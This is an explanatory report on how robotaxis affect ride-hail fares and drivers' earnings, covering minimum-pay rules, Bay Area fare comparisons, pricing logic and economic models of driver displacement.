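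Real car costs may be higher than the 40 cents a mile used here. Michael Reich, a Berkeley economist who helped design New York's pay floor, estimated the value of the Massachusetts settlement in a 2024 opinion piece for CommonWealth Beacon, *AG's gig driver settlement is a good start but only a start*. He assumed that drivers spend about a third of their working time between rides and nearly half their gross earnings on expenses. On that basis, the settlement's floor of $33.35 per engaged hour is worth only $12.90 to $15.40 per working hour.

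**The United Kingdom.** In Britain, drivers' right to minimum pay depends on their employment status. The UK Supreme Court (2021) rejected Uber's argument that its drivers were independent contractors and ruled that they were "workers", a status that gives them a right to the minimum wage and paid leave without making them employees. The courts held that drivers were working whenever they had the app on, were in the area where they could legally operate, and were willing to accept trips, so in principle the minimum wage covers online time.

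That part of the ruling depended on Uber having so few competitors at the time that drivers could not in practice work for another app while logged in, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Today, a driver who waits with several apps open has a weaker claim to be working for any one of them. The British government has proposed making it harder for companies to argue that their workers are self-employed, according to Law360's *UK Seeks To Make Worker Status Harder To Deny*.

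British sales tax (VAT) narrows the cost gap outside London. In 2026 Uber became a booking agent there, so VAT applies only to Uber's own fee, and most drivers earn too little to have to charge it (City AM's *Uber drivers plot exodus as platform swerves 'taxi tax'*). London's licensing rules don't allow this arrangement (National Technology News' *Uber rewrites driver contracts to sidestep new VAT rules on private hire*). A robotaxi company selling rides directly would presumably owe the 20% tax on the whole fare everywhere, which would give human drivers outside London a tax advantage.

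### When drivers wait longer

When robotaxis take trips and drivers wait longer, the minimum-pay rule determines who pays for the extra waiting. The reasoning below is inferred from how such rules work, not from observed effects.

If a law guarantees drivers *G* dollars per online hour and they are engaged for a share *u* of that time, the platform has to pay *G*/*u* per engaged hour. With a guarantee of $30 and utilization of 58%, that is about $52. If utilization falls to 50%, the rate rises to $60, and the minimum for a trip with 24 engaged minutes rises from $20.69 to $24. Utilization would fall that far if drivers lost about 14% of their trips and none of them left.

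Minimum-pay rules raise the cost of a human driver but not of a robotaxi, so the gap widens. If the platform passes the increase on to riders, some will switch to robotaxis, and the remaining drivers will wait even longer for trips. This feedback stops when enough drivers leave or the platform limits how many can log on.

Suppose the law guarantees $52 per engaged hour and nothing for waiting. When utilization falls from 58% to 50%, the trip still costs the platform about $20.69, so the cost gap stays the same. Drivers bear the whole loss, with their earnings falling from $30 to about $26 per online hour.

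New York's formula was designed to work like the online-time guarantee, but the city has never adjusted it continuously. Until 2025 the commission calculated actual utilization each January. If it was at least 53%, the formula used 58% for the following year, and if it was lower, the formula used the actual figure from 1 March. A fall from 58% to 53% had no effect on the minimum, but a fall to just below 53% would have raised it by about 9%. This gave Uber and Lyft a strong reason to keep utilization at 53% or higher.

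The commission has since ended the annual adjustment. It still monitors and publishes utilization, but it can change the rates in the formula only by making a new rule, with public comment. The last revision took about seven months, from the proposal's publication on 3 January 2025 to 1 August, when the new rates took effect (New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission, *Driver Pay Rates*). The 53.3% and 68.5% figures come from data for May 2023 to April 2024, and the March 2026 increase only adjusted pay for inflation.

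In the short run, New York's rule now works like the rules that ignore waiting time. If robotaxis took trips from drivers there, the minimum for each human trip would stay the same and drivers' hourly pay would fall until the commission acted. The city's definition of utilization counts only trips by drivers, so robotaxi trips would not hide the decline in utilization. If passenger time fell to 45% of online time and the commission updated *T* to match, the minimum would rise to 80.7 cents a minute. The minimum for the $20 trip would rise 12%, from $18.67 to $20.93.

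### Two floors and the break-even wage

In the worked example, human-driven cars and robotaxis cost the same when drivers earn $13.80 an hour after car costs. This break-even wage depends on what the cars cost and how they are used, so pay rules do not change it, but they can push drivers' pay further above it.

The driver in that example covers 15 miles per online hour, nine of them with a passenger. Suppose another four miles go on reaching riders, and the hour divides into 30 minutes with a passenger, 10 minutes driving to pickups and 20 minutes waiting, the same proportions as in the $20 trip. The two floors then work out as follows:

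| | New York City | California |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum pay per online hour | $31.98 | $18.33 |
| After car costs of 35 cents a mile | $26.73 | $13.08 |
| Compared with the break-even wage | about $13 above | about $0.70 below |
| Driver and car cost per passenger mile | $3.55 | $2.04 |

The robotaxi, at $2.12 per passenger mile, was 13% cheaper than a driver earning the median taxi wage of $16.67 an hour. New York's pay floor would increase the saving to 40%. California's floor, set by Proposition 22, would not change the saving because this driver already earns more. It would raise the driver's pay only where the local minimum wage was above $21.

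Insurance makes the Californian comparison less favourable to human drivers than the table suggests. Counting the platform's commercial insurance lowers the break-even wage to about $7.50, as calculated earlier, which puts California's floor $5.60 above it. The New York comparison needs no such adjustment because drivers there buy their own insurance, which the mileage rate is meant to cover. Higher car costs would reduce both take-home pay in New York and the break-even wage by the same amount, so the $13 difference would remain.

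New York's pay floor is $3.55 per passenger mile. That is more than the cost of a robotaxi that drives only 30,000 miles a year ($3.14), but less than the cost of one that works only the four busiest hours of the day ($4.09). Depot space in New York would probably raise the robotaxi costs.

The comparison in New York is hypothetical for now. Of these American pay floors, only California's applies in any city on Bloomberg's September 2026 list of Waymo's cities, and it is the lowest in the table. Waymo is therefore expanding mainly where pay rules do little to widen the cost gap.

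### What happened in New York after 2019

New York's minimum-pay standard was meant to pay drivers for all their working time, cover their vehicle expenses, and give companies a reason to keep the number of drivers in line with demand, according to the Center for New York City Affairs' *Revised Expense Model for the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission’s High-Volume For-Hire*. The minimum was initially worth an estimated $27.86 per hour before expenses and $17.22 after, according to the UCLA Labor Center's *Analysis of High Volume For-Hire Vehicle Data for New York City* (2023), which the New York Taxi Workers Alliance commissioned.

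Reich reports that drivers' pay rose in both New York and Seattle, and Ghasemi and colleagues, summarising earlier research, also say that the rule improved incomes in New York. But by their account, the higher pay attracted more drivers, which left fewer trips for each of them. Uber and Lyft raised fares, and demand fell.

It is harder to tell how much of the fare increase the floor caused. Reich writes that fares in New York and Seattle rose no more than in Chicago, which had no pay standard. This is useful evidence, but it relies on one comparison city, and Reich is defending a policy he helped to create. In Minnesota, Uber warned that fares could rise by up to 25% when the state's floor took effect (Star Tribune). The company made that forecast during a political dispute, and it is weak evidence of what riders later paid.

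The best-documented side effect is that Uber and Lyft restricted when drivers could work. The economists behind New York's rule expected the companies to raise utilization by taking on fewer new drivers and encouraging shared rides. Instead, they kept signing up drivers, and shared rides fell by about 95% after February 2019. In 2019 and 2024, Uber and Lyft locked some drivers out of their apps, sometimes in the middle of a shift, to keep utilization up. When one company did this, its drivers moved to the other's app, which gave the other company a reason to do the same.

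Lockouts raised measured utilization and hourly pay for drivers who were still logged in, while others lost hours. The commission concluded that lockouts ultimately reduced drivers' incomes, and this was its main reason for ending the annual adjustment. Companies must now give 72 hours' notice before blocking a driver for a day. After letting a driver log on, they must generally keep the app open to that driver for 16 hours. They can still restrict access with enough notice, so a platform facing a long fall in demand for human drivers could reduce the number working.

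In August 2025 the new formula also cut the minimum rate per mile from $1.414 to $1.241 and raised the rate per minute from 60.5 to 65.9 cents. Minimum pay therefore fell for trips averaging more than about 19 miles an hour and rose for slower trips.

Drivers' median gross earnings ranged from about $1,100 to $1,400 a week between February 2025 and January 2026, according to the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission (2026). That range has barely changed since 2021, although the commission has raised the minimum for each trip several times. Drivers may be completing fewer trips a week or working fewer hours, but it's impossible to tell which from weekly earnings alone.

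The commission says it has seen too little evidence to blame the pay floor for lower demand or lower overall pay. It has an interest in that conclusion, but its critics would also have trouble proving that the floor is to blame. The city capped for-hire vehicle licences at around the same time, and the pandemic began a year after the rule took effect. Both changed the number of drivers and the demand for rides, so simply comparing New York before and after 2019 can't isolate the floor's effect.

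### Lyft's 2024 guarantee

Lyft's voluntary pay guarantee is a cleaner test. In February 2024, Lyft began guaranteeing drivers at least 70% of what their riders paid each week, after external fees, and showing them how it divided each fare. If the external fees on the $20 trip are the $1.50 in public charges and the $3.50 for insurance, the guarantee is 70% of the remaining $15, or $10.50, slightly less than the $11 the driver received.

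Lyft introduced the policy in its major markets and extended it nationwide three months later. Li, Liu and Sundararajan (2026), in *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies*, used the delay to measure the policy's effect. They had data on about 47 million rides in the Los Angeles market, which got the policy early, and two neighbouring markets, which got it later. Their main method, difference-in-differences, compares the change among drivers affected by an event with the change among unaffected drivers over the same period.

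The policy increased drivers' weekly hours on Lyft by 8.6% to 33.3%, depending on the statistical model. The increase was about 26% larger for full-time drivers than for part-time ones. Drivers also earned more per hour and per trip. Rides per active hour rose by 6.1% to 20.1%, according to NYU Stern (2026), the researchers' university. More riders opened the app and completed bookings, and Lyft's revenue rose.

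Some of these gains probably came from drivers moving hours from Uber to Lyft. Preliminary results suggest this, since drivers who also worked for other platforms responded more strongly. If every platform had introduced the same guarantee, the effect on total hours could have been much smaller. The guarantee and clearer pay information were also introduced together, which makes their effects harder to separate, although the researchers found signs that each had its own effect.

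Li and colleagues conclude that voluntary guarantees may be a viable substitute for minimum-wage laws. Their study supports a narrower conclusion, because it did not compare Lyft's guarantee with a legal minimum. All three markets were in California, where Proposition 22 already set a legal minimum, and Lyft's guarantee came on top of it. Lyft supplied the data but did not fund the work.

A guaranteed share of fares also does little to protect drivers from competition with robotaxis. If cheaper robotaxi rides force Lyft to cut fares by 20%, the guaranteed payment for each trip falls by 20% too. If a driver gets half as many trips, Lyft can meet the guarantee by paying 70% of a much smaller weekly total of fares.

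## Do robotaxis charge less than human drivers?

Waymo charged more than Uber and Lyft in both large fare comparisons in the San Francisco area. Tesla charged less than all three in the later comparison, but its cars there had human drivers. Fares can therefore differ a lot from what costs alone would suggest.

### Fares in the San Francisco area

The most detailed data come from Obi, an app that compares prices and waiting times across ride-hailing services. From 25 March to 25 April 2025, it collected nearly 90,000 price offers in San Francisco from Waymo, UberX and Lyft's standard service. CleanTechnica (2025) reported that Obi compared requests for the same routes at the same times. Obi found that a Waymo cost on average 31% more than an Uber and 41% more than a Lyft. *As the race for autonomy heats up* (Molla) reports that a Waymo ride at peak hours cost about $9.50 more than an Uber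 and $11 more than a Lyft.

Obi's second study added Tesla and covered nearly 95,000 rides in San Francisco and the South Bay from 27 November 2025 to 1 January 2026. In the table, the 2025 averages come from InsideEVs' *‘It’s More Expensive In SF’*, the later averages from Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026), the medians from Obi (2026) and the waits from The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup*.

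| Service | Average fare, spring 2025 | Average fare, winter 2025–26 | Median fare, winter 2025–26 | Average wait, winter 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | $20.43 | $19.69 | $17.25 | 5.7 minutes |
| Uber | $15.58 | $17.47 | $14.94 | 3.2 minutes |
| Lyft | $14.44 | $15.47 | $12.99 | 5.1 minutes |
| Tesla (with a driver) | not included | $8.17 | $7.39 | 15.3 minutes |

By the winter, Waymo's average fare was only 13% above Uber's and 27% above Lyft's, mostly because fares rose on the human-driven services. Uber's increase accounts for $1.89 of the $2.63 by which the gap between Waymo and Uber shrank. But the second study covered a larger area and ran from Thanksgiving to New Year's Day, when travel is unusual, so some of the change may not be due to competition.

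The figures are also quoted prices rather than fares people paid. Molla's *Tesla's Robotaxi is way cheaper than Uber, Lyft, or Waymo* reports that Obi's data consist of simulated ride requests. Riders can compare two apps and take the cheaper car, so they probably pay less on average than the quotes suggest. Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride* (2026) found that Uber and Lyft also give different people very different prices for the same ride. These problems could easily shift a 13% gap by a few points, but they can't explain why Tesla cost half as much as Lyft.

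### Tesla's cheap rides in California

In California, Tesla's Robotaxi service had the lowest fares, even though Tesla was paying for both a car and a driver. The drivers it employed there used its Full Self-Driving software and worked under a charter permit, according to The Rideshare Guy. A Barclays analyst cited by Axios thought that getting permission to run driverless cars in the state could take until 2027.

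A rough calculation suggests that the fares didn't even cover the driver's pay. Suppose a Tesla took 15 minutes to reach the rider and another 15 to make the trip. It could complete two rides an hour and bring in about $16.34, slightly less than California's minimum wage for employees, which was $16.50 at the time. If the car spent part of the wait finishing an earlier trip, it could have completed a few more rides, but the fares also had to cover the car, electricity and insurance.

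According to Axios, Tesla was probably subsidising rides to establish itself, as Uber and Lyft did in their early years. Tesla's cars probably also cost less than Waymo's, but a cheaper car doesn't reduce a driver's wage.

The average Tesla ride was $9.30 cheaper than an Uber, but the car took 12 minutes longer to arrive. A rider who took the Tesla therefore saved about $46 for each hour of extra waiting, which is a good deal for many people but not for someone late for a flight. Tesla had about 156 cars in the area, compared with roughly 1,000 Waymos, and its prices rarely went above $10 or rose with demand. When a service doesn't raise its prices at busy times, more people want rides than its cars can provide, so riders have to wait.

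### Fares in other cities

Obi's fare studies cover only the Bay Area, but Waymo's prices may be more competitive elsewhere. In Los Angeles, InsideEVs cites an analysis in which a 6.3-mile ride averaged $23.09 with Waymo and $23.81 with UberX. It's hard to know how typical those prices are without the sample size or the times of day.

Tesla has run cars without drivers in Texas, and its fares there have also been low, though they have risen in Austin. It started there in June 2025 with a promotional flat fare of $4.20. By March 2026 it charged $3 plus $1.40 a mile, or $10 for a five-mile trip, according to the price guide ThePricer. In Dallas the introductory fare was $3.25 plus $1 a mile, or $8.25 for five miles, according to Torque News. Neither site is a strong source, and neither compared Tesla with Uber or Lyft on matching trips.

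These fares also applied to very few cars. In June 2026 Tesla had 42 vehicles in Texas and Waymo had 577 (Popa, 2026, *Waymo launches a $29.99/month subscription for its most frequent robotaxi riders*). Tesla has since added the Cybercab, a two-door car with no steering wheel or pedals, in Austin and Dallas, and plans to start in Miami on 10 December 2026 (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*).

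Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, began charging passengers in Las Vegas on 10 August 2026. It said its fares would be similar to the "comfort" tier on other apps, which usually costs 20% to 40% more than a standard ride, according to Carscoops' *Zoox Robotaxi Skips The Human Driver*, which cited Reuters. The fare is a base charge plus charges for the time and distance of the best route, and riders don't pay more if the car takes a longer one.

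The comfort tier is a rough guide to what Zoox charges. When the Carscoops writer checked a trip into Detroit, Uber's comfort option cost 56% more than its standard one ($81 against $52), while Lyft's cost only 10% more ($96 against $87). Zoox's own prices also varied by city. It charged a premium in one city, but its rides in the same kind of vehicle in San Francisco were free in September 2026, according to TechSpot's *Zoox is taking on Waymo in San Francisco with free rides* (2026).

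### Why a cheaper service may charge more

A company with few cars has little reason to cut its fares. Suppose a fleet can provide 2,000 rides a day, and that 2,000 people a day would take one at $20 but 3,000 would at $15 (these are invented figures). The cars are full at $20. Cutting the fare to $15 would attract another 1,000 riders whom the company can't carry and reduce its revenue by $10,000 a day. This is true even if each ride costs only $3 to provide, because the fare depends on what riders will pay for a limited number of cars.

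This fits what Obi found in 2025, when Waymo had the longest waits of the three services and its fares rose most at peak hours. Waymo has since begun selling priority to its most frequent riders in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, through an invitation-only plan that costs $29.99 a month and lets them "skip the line" (Waymo, 2026). People wouldn't pay for priority if a car were always available, though the plan is also a way to keep good customers. Members get 10% of their fares back as credit, which exceeds the fee for anyone who spends more than about $300 a month.

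Some riders will also pay extra to have no driver. In Obi's 2025 survey of more than 500 people in Phoenix, Los Angeles and San Francisco, 42.7% said they would pay a premium of up to $10. Among those who had used Waymo, 70% preferred it to Uber and Lyft. People who choose to try a Waymo are more likely to enjoy it, and people don't always pay what they say they would, but Waymo's sales at higher fares suggest that at least some riders do prefer it. The attractions include privacy, a quiet car, a consistent style of driving and perhaps novelty, which will wear off.

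Uber and Lyft rides cost less than Waymo rides before tips, but tipping narrows the gap. At average winter fares, a rider who tipped an Uber driver $2.22, or about 13%, paid as much as a Waymo passenger. A Lyft rider would have had to tip 27%.

Robotaxis could raise fares across the market. Lian and van Ryzin (2025), in *Capturing the Benefits of Autonomous Vehicles in Ride Hailing*, modelled a city where a fixed robotaxi fleet and a flexible pool of human drivers serve uncertain demand. They found that fares can be higher than with human drivers alone if one company owns all the robotaxis, the robotaxis and drivers use separate apps, and drivers are quick to leave when their earnings fall. The model assumes that a larger network dispatches cars more efficiently because the nearest car is likely to be closer. Splitting the market between two apps therefore makes dispatch less efficient, and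 the human network shrinks further as drivers leave.

San Francisco in 2025 looked quite like this case. Waymo had its own app and was by far the largest robotaxi operator, and Uber and Lyft raised their fares as it grew. But two rounds of price quotes aren't enough to show that Waymo caused the increase.

In the model, only a platform shared by robotaxis and human drivers has lower fares than a market with human drivers alone under every set of conditions the researchers considered. If the model is right, Waymo's plan to launch its own app in Austin and Atlanta in January 2028 could be bad for riders there, because cheaper robotaxis would no longer be sure to lower fares.

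### What would push fares down

With more cars, an operator has to find more riders. If the fleet in the example doubles its capacity to 4,000 rides a day, half of them go unsold at $20. After the $3 cost of providing each ride, the company makes $34,000 a day at a fare of $20 and $36,000 at $15, so it now gains from cutting the fare. If 4,000 people would ride at $10, that fare would fill every car but make the company only $28,000, so a company with no rival would rather leave some cars idle. Waymo's record in San Francisco is at least consistent with fares falling as a fleet grows. Between Obi's two studies, its fleet there grew from 800 to more than 1,000 cars, while its average fare fell by 3.6%.

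A robotaxi company with a rival has more reason to cut fares, because it can win riders from the other company's cars. Lian and van Ryzin found that competing robotaxi fleets always led to lower fares than a single owner did. Competition may cut fares by more than the companies save on drivers. UCLA Anderson Review's *Robotaxis Aren’t Sure Route to Ride-Hailing Profits* describes Auyon Siddiq and Terry Taylor's model of two ride-hail platforms that could add driverless cars. In their model, a platform that has already paid for its cars lowers fares to fill them, and its rival has to follow. If the cars are expensive and riders switch easily, both platforms can end up less profitable than they were with human drivers.

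The largest discounts are likely at quiet times, because most of a robotaxi's costs are fixed. In the example from the cost section, electricity, wear and other costs of driving, including empty miles, made up only about 58 cents of the $2.12 per passenger mile. A five-mile ride in a car that would otherwise sit idle therefore adds about $2.90 to the operator's costs. The economist Joe Cortright predicted in Strong Towns' *The Price of Autonomous Cars* (2016) that operators would earn enough at peak times to pay for the cars, and could then sell off-peak rides for less than their full cost.

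A human driver can't match that for long. The driver in the $20 trip needed $3.20 to cover the cost of the car, and at that price would have earned nothing for 36 minutes of work. Drivers could therefore lose off-peak trips even while Waymo remains more expensive on average.

An operator can also lower fares for only some riders. Since 22 September 2026, Waymo has given $2.85 back to riders who take one of its cars after using public transit (Dow 2026, *Waymo riders can now get $2.85 back when pairing a ride*). That is about 14% of the average Bay Area fare in Obi's winter study. Someone who has just got off a bus probably cares more about price than someone leaving a restaurant, so the credit can attract new riders without a general price cut.

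### Charging less than a ride costs

A robotaxi company can charge less than its rival's costs indefinitely without losing money. In the worked example, a fare of $2.30 per passenger mile would cover the robotaxi's cost of $2.12 but not the $2.44 cost of a ride with a driver on the median taxi wage.

A $1.50 fare would be below the robotaxi's full cost. That price can still make sense for an idle car, because it more than covers the 58 cents that the extra mile adds. But if every ride sold for $1.50, someone would have to make up the difference. Below 58 cents, each additional ride would increase the loss, so the company could only justify such a price as advertising or a way to gain market share. Cost also matters in American antitrust law, where a company that accuses a rival of predatory pricing generally has to show that the rival charged less than its own costs and was likely to recover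 the losses later.

Tesla's California fares were almost certainly below its costs, since it had to pay drivers. Its Texas fares are harder to judge. They were between $1.65 and $2 a mile on a five-mile trip, while a $45,000 robotaxi cost $1.59 a mile in the worked example. Those fares could cover the cost of running a busy car, but probably not the cost of setting up a service for a few dozen cars.

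Waymo appears to be in a stronger position. The investment research firm Sacra estimated that Waymo's revenue was running at $355 million a year in February 2026 (Asplund, in *Waymo vs. Tesla vs. Baidu*). Waymo's remote assistance figures for the same month imply a fleet of about 3,000 cars, so each car was bringing in roughly $118,000 a year. The blog Live in the Future put the yearly cost of one of Waymo's older Jaguars at about $65,400. If both estimates are roughly right, Waymo's fares more than cover the cost of its cars, which suggests its prices don't depend on a subsidy for each ride.

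The company as a whole could still be losing a lot of money, because the $65,400 excludes spending on engineers and new cities, and much of the cost of running the business. Waymo, Zoox and Tesla's robotaxi service all belong to much larger companies, and good figures for their current losses are hard to find. Earlier spending is better documented. According to Asplund's *Booking.com of robotaxi*, developers spent more than $30 billion between 2015 and 2022, in a first wave that ended with the closure of Cruise, Argo AI and Uber's self-driving unit.

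## What do economic models predict for drivers when robotaxis arrive?

When robotaxis take trips from human drivers, the effect on drivers' pay depends largely on how many drivers quit, because each one who quits leaves more trips for the rest. Most models of this adjustment predict fewer drivers, but they differ on what happens to the pay of those who stay, and in one model robotaxis can raise it.

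### Pay falls, then drivers leave

Suppose 5,000 drivers share 10,000 trips an hour, and each trip pays $12 (invented figures). Together they make $120,000 an hour, or $24 each. Robotaxis then take 15% of the trips. The remaining 8,500 trips bring in $102,000, so each driver's hourly earnings drop to $20.40.

Earnings can't stay below $24 an hour if every driver could make that much elsewhere. Some drivers leave, the others wait less between trips, and earnings return to $24 once 4,250 drivers remain. By then, the number of drivers has fallen by 15%, as has the number of trips. Someone who checked only hourly pay a year later would miss this decline and conclude that robotaxis hadn't harmed drivers.

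In reality, some drivers have better alternatives than others, so pay recovers only partly. How far depends on the elasticity of labour supply, which here means the percentage by which the number of drivers falls when hourly earnings across the city's whole ride-hail market fall by 1%. If the elasticity is a constant *e* and trips fall to a share *q* of their old level, then:

new hourly pay = old pay × *q*^(1/(1 + *e*))

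new number of drivers = old number × *q*^(*e*/(1 + *e*))

The table applies these formulas to the example. The last column shows how much worse off drivers are as a group after counting what those who leave could earn elsewhere.

| Elasticity | Hourly pay | Drivers | Net loss to drivers per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (nobody leaves) | $20.40 | 5,000 | $18,000 |
| 1 | $22.13 | 4,610 | $9,000 |
| 4 | $23.23 | 4,390 | $3,600 |
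| Unlimited | $24.00 | 4,250 | None |

Drivers' income from ride-hailing falls by $18,000 an hour in every row, but they lose less overall when they have better alternatives. The last row is optimistic because it requires enough jobs at $24 an hour and assumes that leaving costs nothing, which isn't true for someone who borrowed money to buy a car for the work.

The example also assumes that pay per trip stays constant. If competition from robotaxis cuts that pay by 10%, to $10.80, the remaining trips bring in only $91,800 an hour, enough to pay 3,825 drivers $24 each.

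Research on ride-hail taxes suggests that drivers do leave fairly readily. If a city taxes each ride by $1 and the platform takes the money out of drivers' pay, drivers with nowhere else to go will accept the cut. But if many of them quit, the platform runs short of cars and has to restore their pay, so riders end up paying the tax. Hall (2026), in *Ride-hailing and Urban Transportation*, reports that two recent studies, by Tarduno and Leccese, found that riders pay most of the tax. This fits earlier research, some of it Hall's own, that found the supply of drivers to be highly elastic.

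A tax on all ride-hail trips is a useful comparison because drivers can't avoid it by switching apps. Drivers' flat weekly earnings in New York also fit the theory, though the licence cap and the lockouts could explain them too.

A large robotaxi fleet could have a much larger effect than these taxes. If robotaxis took half of all trips, the drivers with good alternatives would already have left, so hourly pay would probably recover less.

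### When robotaxis get the first pick of trips

A platform that dispatches both robotaxis and human drivers can decide who gets each trip. Francisco Castro, Jian Gao and Sébastien Martin modelled such a platform, which owns its robotaxis. Gao's doctoral dissertation, *On the Societal Impact of Human-Technology Interaction* (2024), describes the model in full.

Riders in this model give up if no car is free. The platform decides where cars wait and which kind of car gets each request. Fares are fixed, and drivers keep a fixed share of them. Drivers join or leave until their total pay equals what they could all earn elsewhere:

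drivers' share × fares from human-driven trips = outside option × number of drivers

The platform keeps the whole fare from a robotaxi trip, so it usually sends robotaxis first. Drivers get the leftover trips, and more of them quit than there are robotaxis to replace them.

One of the dissertation's numerical examples shows how this happens. Drivers keep 60% of fares, and solving the equations gives about 79 drivers at the start, each carrying a passenger 37% of the time. The platform then adds ten robotaxis. Because they are offered trips first, they are busy 95% of the time, and each does the work of about 2.6 drivers. About 26 drivers leave, so the city has 63 cars instead of 79.

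The share of ride requests the platform serves falls only slightly at first, from 98% to 97%. By the time it has 27 robotaxis, only 11 drivers remain and it serves 91%. Losing drivers any faster would now cost the platform more in fares than it would gain, so it starts giving the remaining drivers a larger share of the trips. Each new robotaxi then replaces one driver, and service stays the same until the last driver leaves, at about 38 robotaxis. After that, service improves as the fleet grows.

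Drivers in the example are idle unusually often, so it overstates how many of them a robotaxi replaces. At New York's utilization rate of about 53%, a robotaxi that was almost always busy would replace just under two drivers.

In this model, the platform earns most by keeping its robotaxis downtown, where requests are frequent. Drivers therefore lose trips and are left with more of the work in the quieter outskirts, where they wait longer for requests.

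The researchers tested this in a simulation of New York, using records of about 1.1 million Uber, Lyft and Via trips taken around midday on workdays in January 2020. Simulated riders chose between robotaxis and human drivers based on price, waiting time and any preference for one kind of car, and the platform set prices to maximise its profit. Drivers kept 75% of fares and needed to average $33 an hour.

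With no robotaxis, 14,000 drivers served 90.2% of requests. With 8,000 robotaxis, nearly all the drivers had left and the platform served 68.7%. The share served fell by 8 percentage points in Times Square and by 31 in Central Harlem. The average wait for a car rose from 1.3 to 3.2 minutes.

The simulation can't show whether robotaxis reduce hourly pay, because it assumes drivers leave until the rest earn $33 an hour. The researchers also chose the size of the robotaxi fleet and left out the cost of buying it. A real platform turning away almost a third of its customers would have a strong reason to buy more cars if they were cheap enough. The worst results therefore describe a transition, though it could last for years.

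The drop in service also depends on how much of each fare drivers keep. If they keep 60% instead of 75%, adding 8,000 robotaxis lowers the share of requests served by 10 percentage points instead of about 22. If they keep only half, the share served rises by 18 points. Few people are willing to drive for half the fare, so the platform serves only 47% of requests before the robotaxis are added. It also makes so much on each human-driven trip that it tries to keep its drivers. UCLA Anderson Review's *Uber's Conundrum* describes another version of the simulation, in which service fell from 93% with 13,000 drivers to 84% with 9,000 robotaxis and no drivers.

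In Jian Gao's model, a platform replaces all its drivers only if the hourly cost of owning a robotaxi is below a threshold, which is higher when drivers have better alternatives to working for the platform. Above the threshold, a mix of robotaxis and human drivers can be more profitable. Wei, Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Ride-Sharing Networks with Mixed Autonomy*, also found a range of robotaxi costs for which a mix is the most profitable choice. Both models leave out daily peaks in demand, which give the platform another reason to keep drivers.

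### Drivers who choose where to wait

Castro and his colleagues' main model assumes the platform can put every car where it wants, including those with human drivers. Real drivers decide for themselves where to wait. Benjaafar, Wang and Yang studied this choice in *The Impact of Automation on Workers When Workers Are Strategic* (2025) and found that robotaxis can sometimes increase both drivers' pay and the number of drivers.

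The model has two places, like a busy centre and a quiet suburb. All trips run between them, and far more people want to leave the centre than the suburb. Drivers therefore keep ending up in the suburb, where they can wait for one of the few trips back or return empty. Waiting may be better for each driver, but it leaves people in the centre without a ride. The platform can get drivers to return by recruiting so many that the queue in the suburb is too long to be worth joining, but it then has to pay enough to attract drivers who will be idle much of the time.

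The platform can instead use robotaxis for all the trips from the suburb. Drivers then have no reason to wait there, so they go back to the centre and carry more passengers. This means the platform makes more money from each additional driver, and it raises pay to recruit more of them. Benjaafar and colleagues call this the incentive effect. It works against the displacement effect, the usual loss of work to robotaxis.

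The equations in an earlier version of the same research (Yang 2023, in *Essays on On-Demand Transportation Services*) show how large the gain can be. Suppose riders request 20 trips an hour from the suburb and 200 from the centre, and each trip takes an hour. There are 500 potential drivers, whose outside options are spread evenly between zero and the fares a constantly occupied car would collect.

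Without robotaxis, the platform hires 40 drivers and serves only the trips that balance in both directions. Each driver earns 8% of the fares a constantly occupied car collects. If owning a robotaxi costs 60% of those fares, the platform buys 40 robotaxis to do the original drivers' work and hires 125 drivers to carry more riders from the centre. These drivers return empty every time, but each earns 25% of a constantly occupied car's fares. The number of drivers and their hourly earnings both roughly triple.

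With these inputs, drivers gain only if there are between about 300 and 600 potential drivers. Above 600, the platform would have recruited enough people to serve the centre anyway. Below 300, drivers are too expensive to recruit for that work, and below about 130 some of them lose their jobs to robotaxis. The price of robotaxis matters too. If they are very cheap, the platform can use them for most trips, and if they are very expensive, it won't buy enough to change where drivers wait.

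Drivers in this model do better than they would without robotaxis only if the platform sends robotaxis first, rather than giving drivers priority or choosing at random. But in Castro and his colleagues' model, drivers leave so quickly because the platform sends robotaxis first. The results differ because that platform already controls where drivers wait, so robotaxis can't improve their positioning, and drivers' share of the fare is fixed, so the platform can't raise their pay to recruit more.

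The incentive effect is plausible where traffic is very one-sided, such as commuters travelling into a city centre in the morning. But the large gain in the example also depends on a single platform that had been hiring few people at very low pay. The gain would be smaller in a city where drivers already move around efficiently, or where two platforms compete for them.

Shuqin Gao and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Autonomous Vehicles on Ride-Hailing Platforms with Strategic Human Drivers*, model a platform that first decides where to send its robotaxis and how much of the demand to show to human drivers. The drivers then go where they expect to earn the most, and they may have to queue there.

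A platform that plans its robotaxi routes without considering this response can reduce its own profit. Suppose downtown trips are the most profitable and it gives them all to robotaxis. Drivers who made a living by combining downtown and suburban trips may log off, and the platform loses the suburban fares as well. It could make more money by leaving drivers some of the downtown trips. Drivers therefore have some protection as long as the platform needs them to cover places or times that its robotaxis can't.

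This protection may be stronger when another company owns the robotaxis, because a platform that has bought its own fleet loses more by leaving it idle. According to Jian Gao, Freund and colleagues found in a 2022 model that a platform may underuse outsourced robotaxis so that enough drivers stay. Uber is in roughly this position with Waymo's cars in Austin and Atlanta.

### Competition between companies

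Rival platforms compete for both riders and drivers. Siddiq and Taylor (2022), in *Ride-Hailing Platforms*, included both kinds of competition in their model of two platforms that could add robotaxis. An early draft of Siddiq and Taylor's *Ride-hailing Platforms* sets out the basic game. A platform first decides how many robotaxis to acquire, and then both platforms set fares and driver pay. In simplified notation:

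riders on platform 1 = *a* − *b* × (its fare) + *c* × (its rival's fare)

drivers on platform 1 = *d* × (its pay) − *f* × (its rival's pay)

A high *c* means that riders switch easily between apps, and a high *f* means that drivers do. The platform uses its robotaxis first and hires drivers to meet any remaining demand. It therefore needs fewer drivers and can pay them less, because those who still work for it are willing to accept lower pay.

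In the draft, only one of the two platforms has robotaxis, but they can affect drivers at both. When the first platform cuts pay, the second can recruit drivers more easily. The second platform can benefit from its rival's robotaxis if easier recruitment outweighs the loss of riders to the rival's lower fares. If Uber had robotaxis in a city and Lyft didn't, Lyft drivers' pay could still fall.

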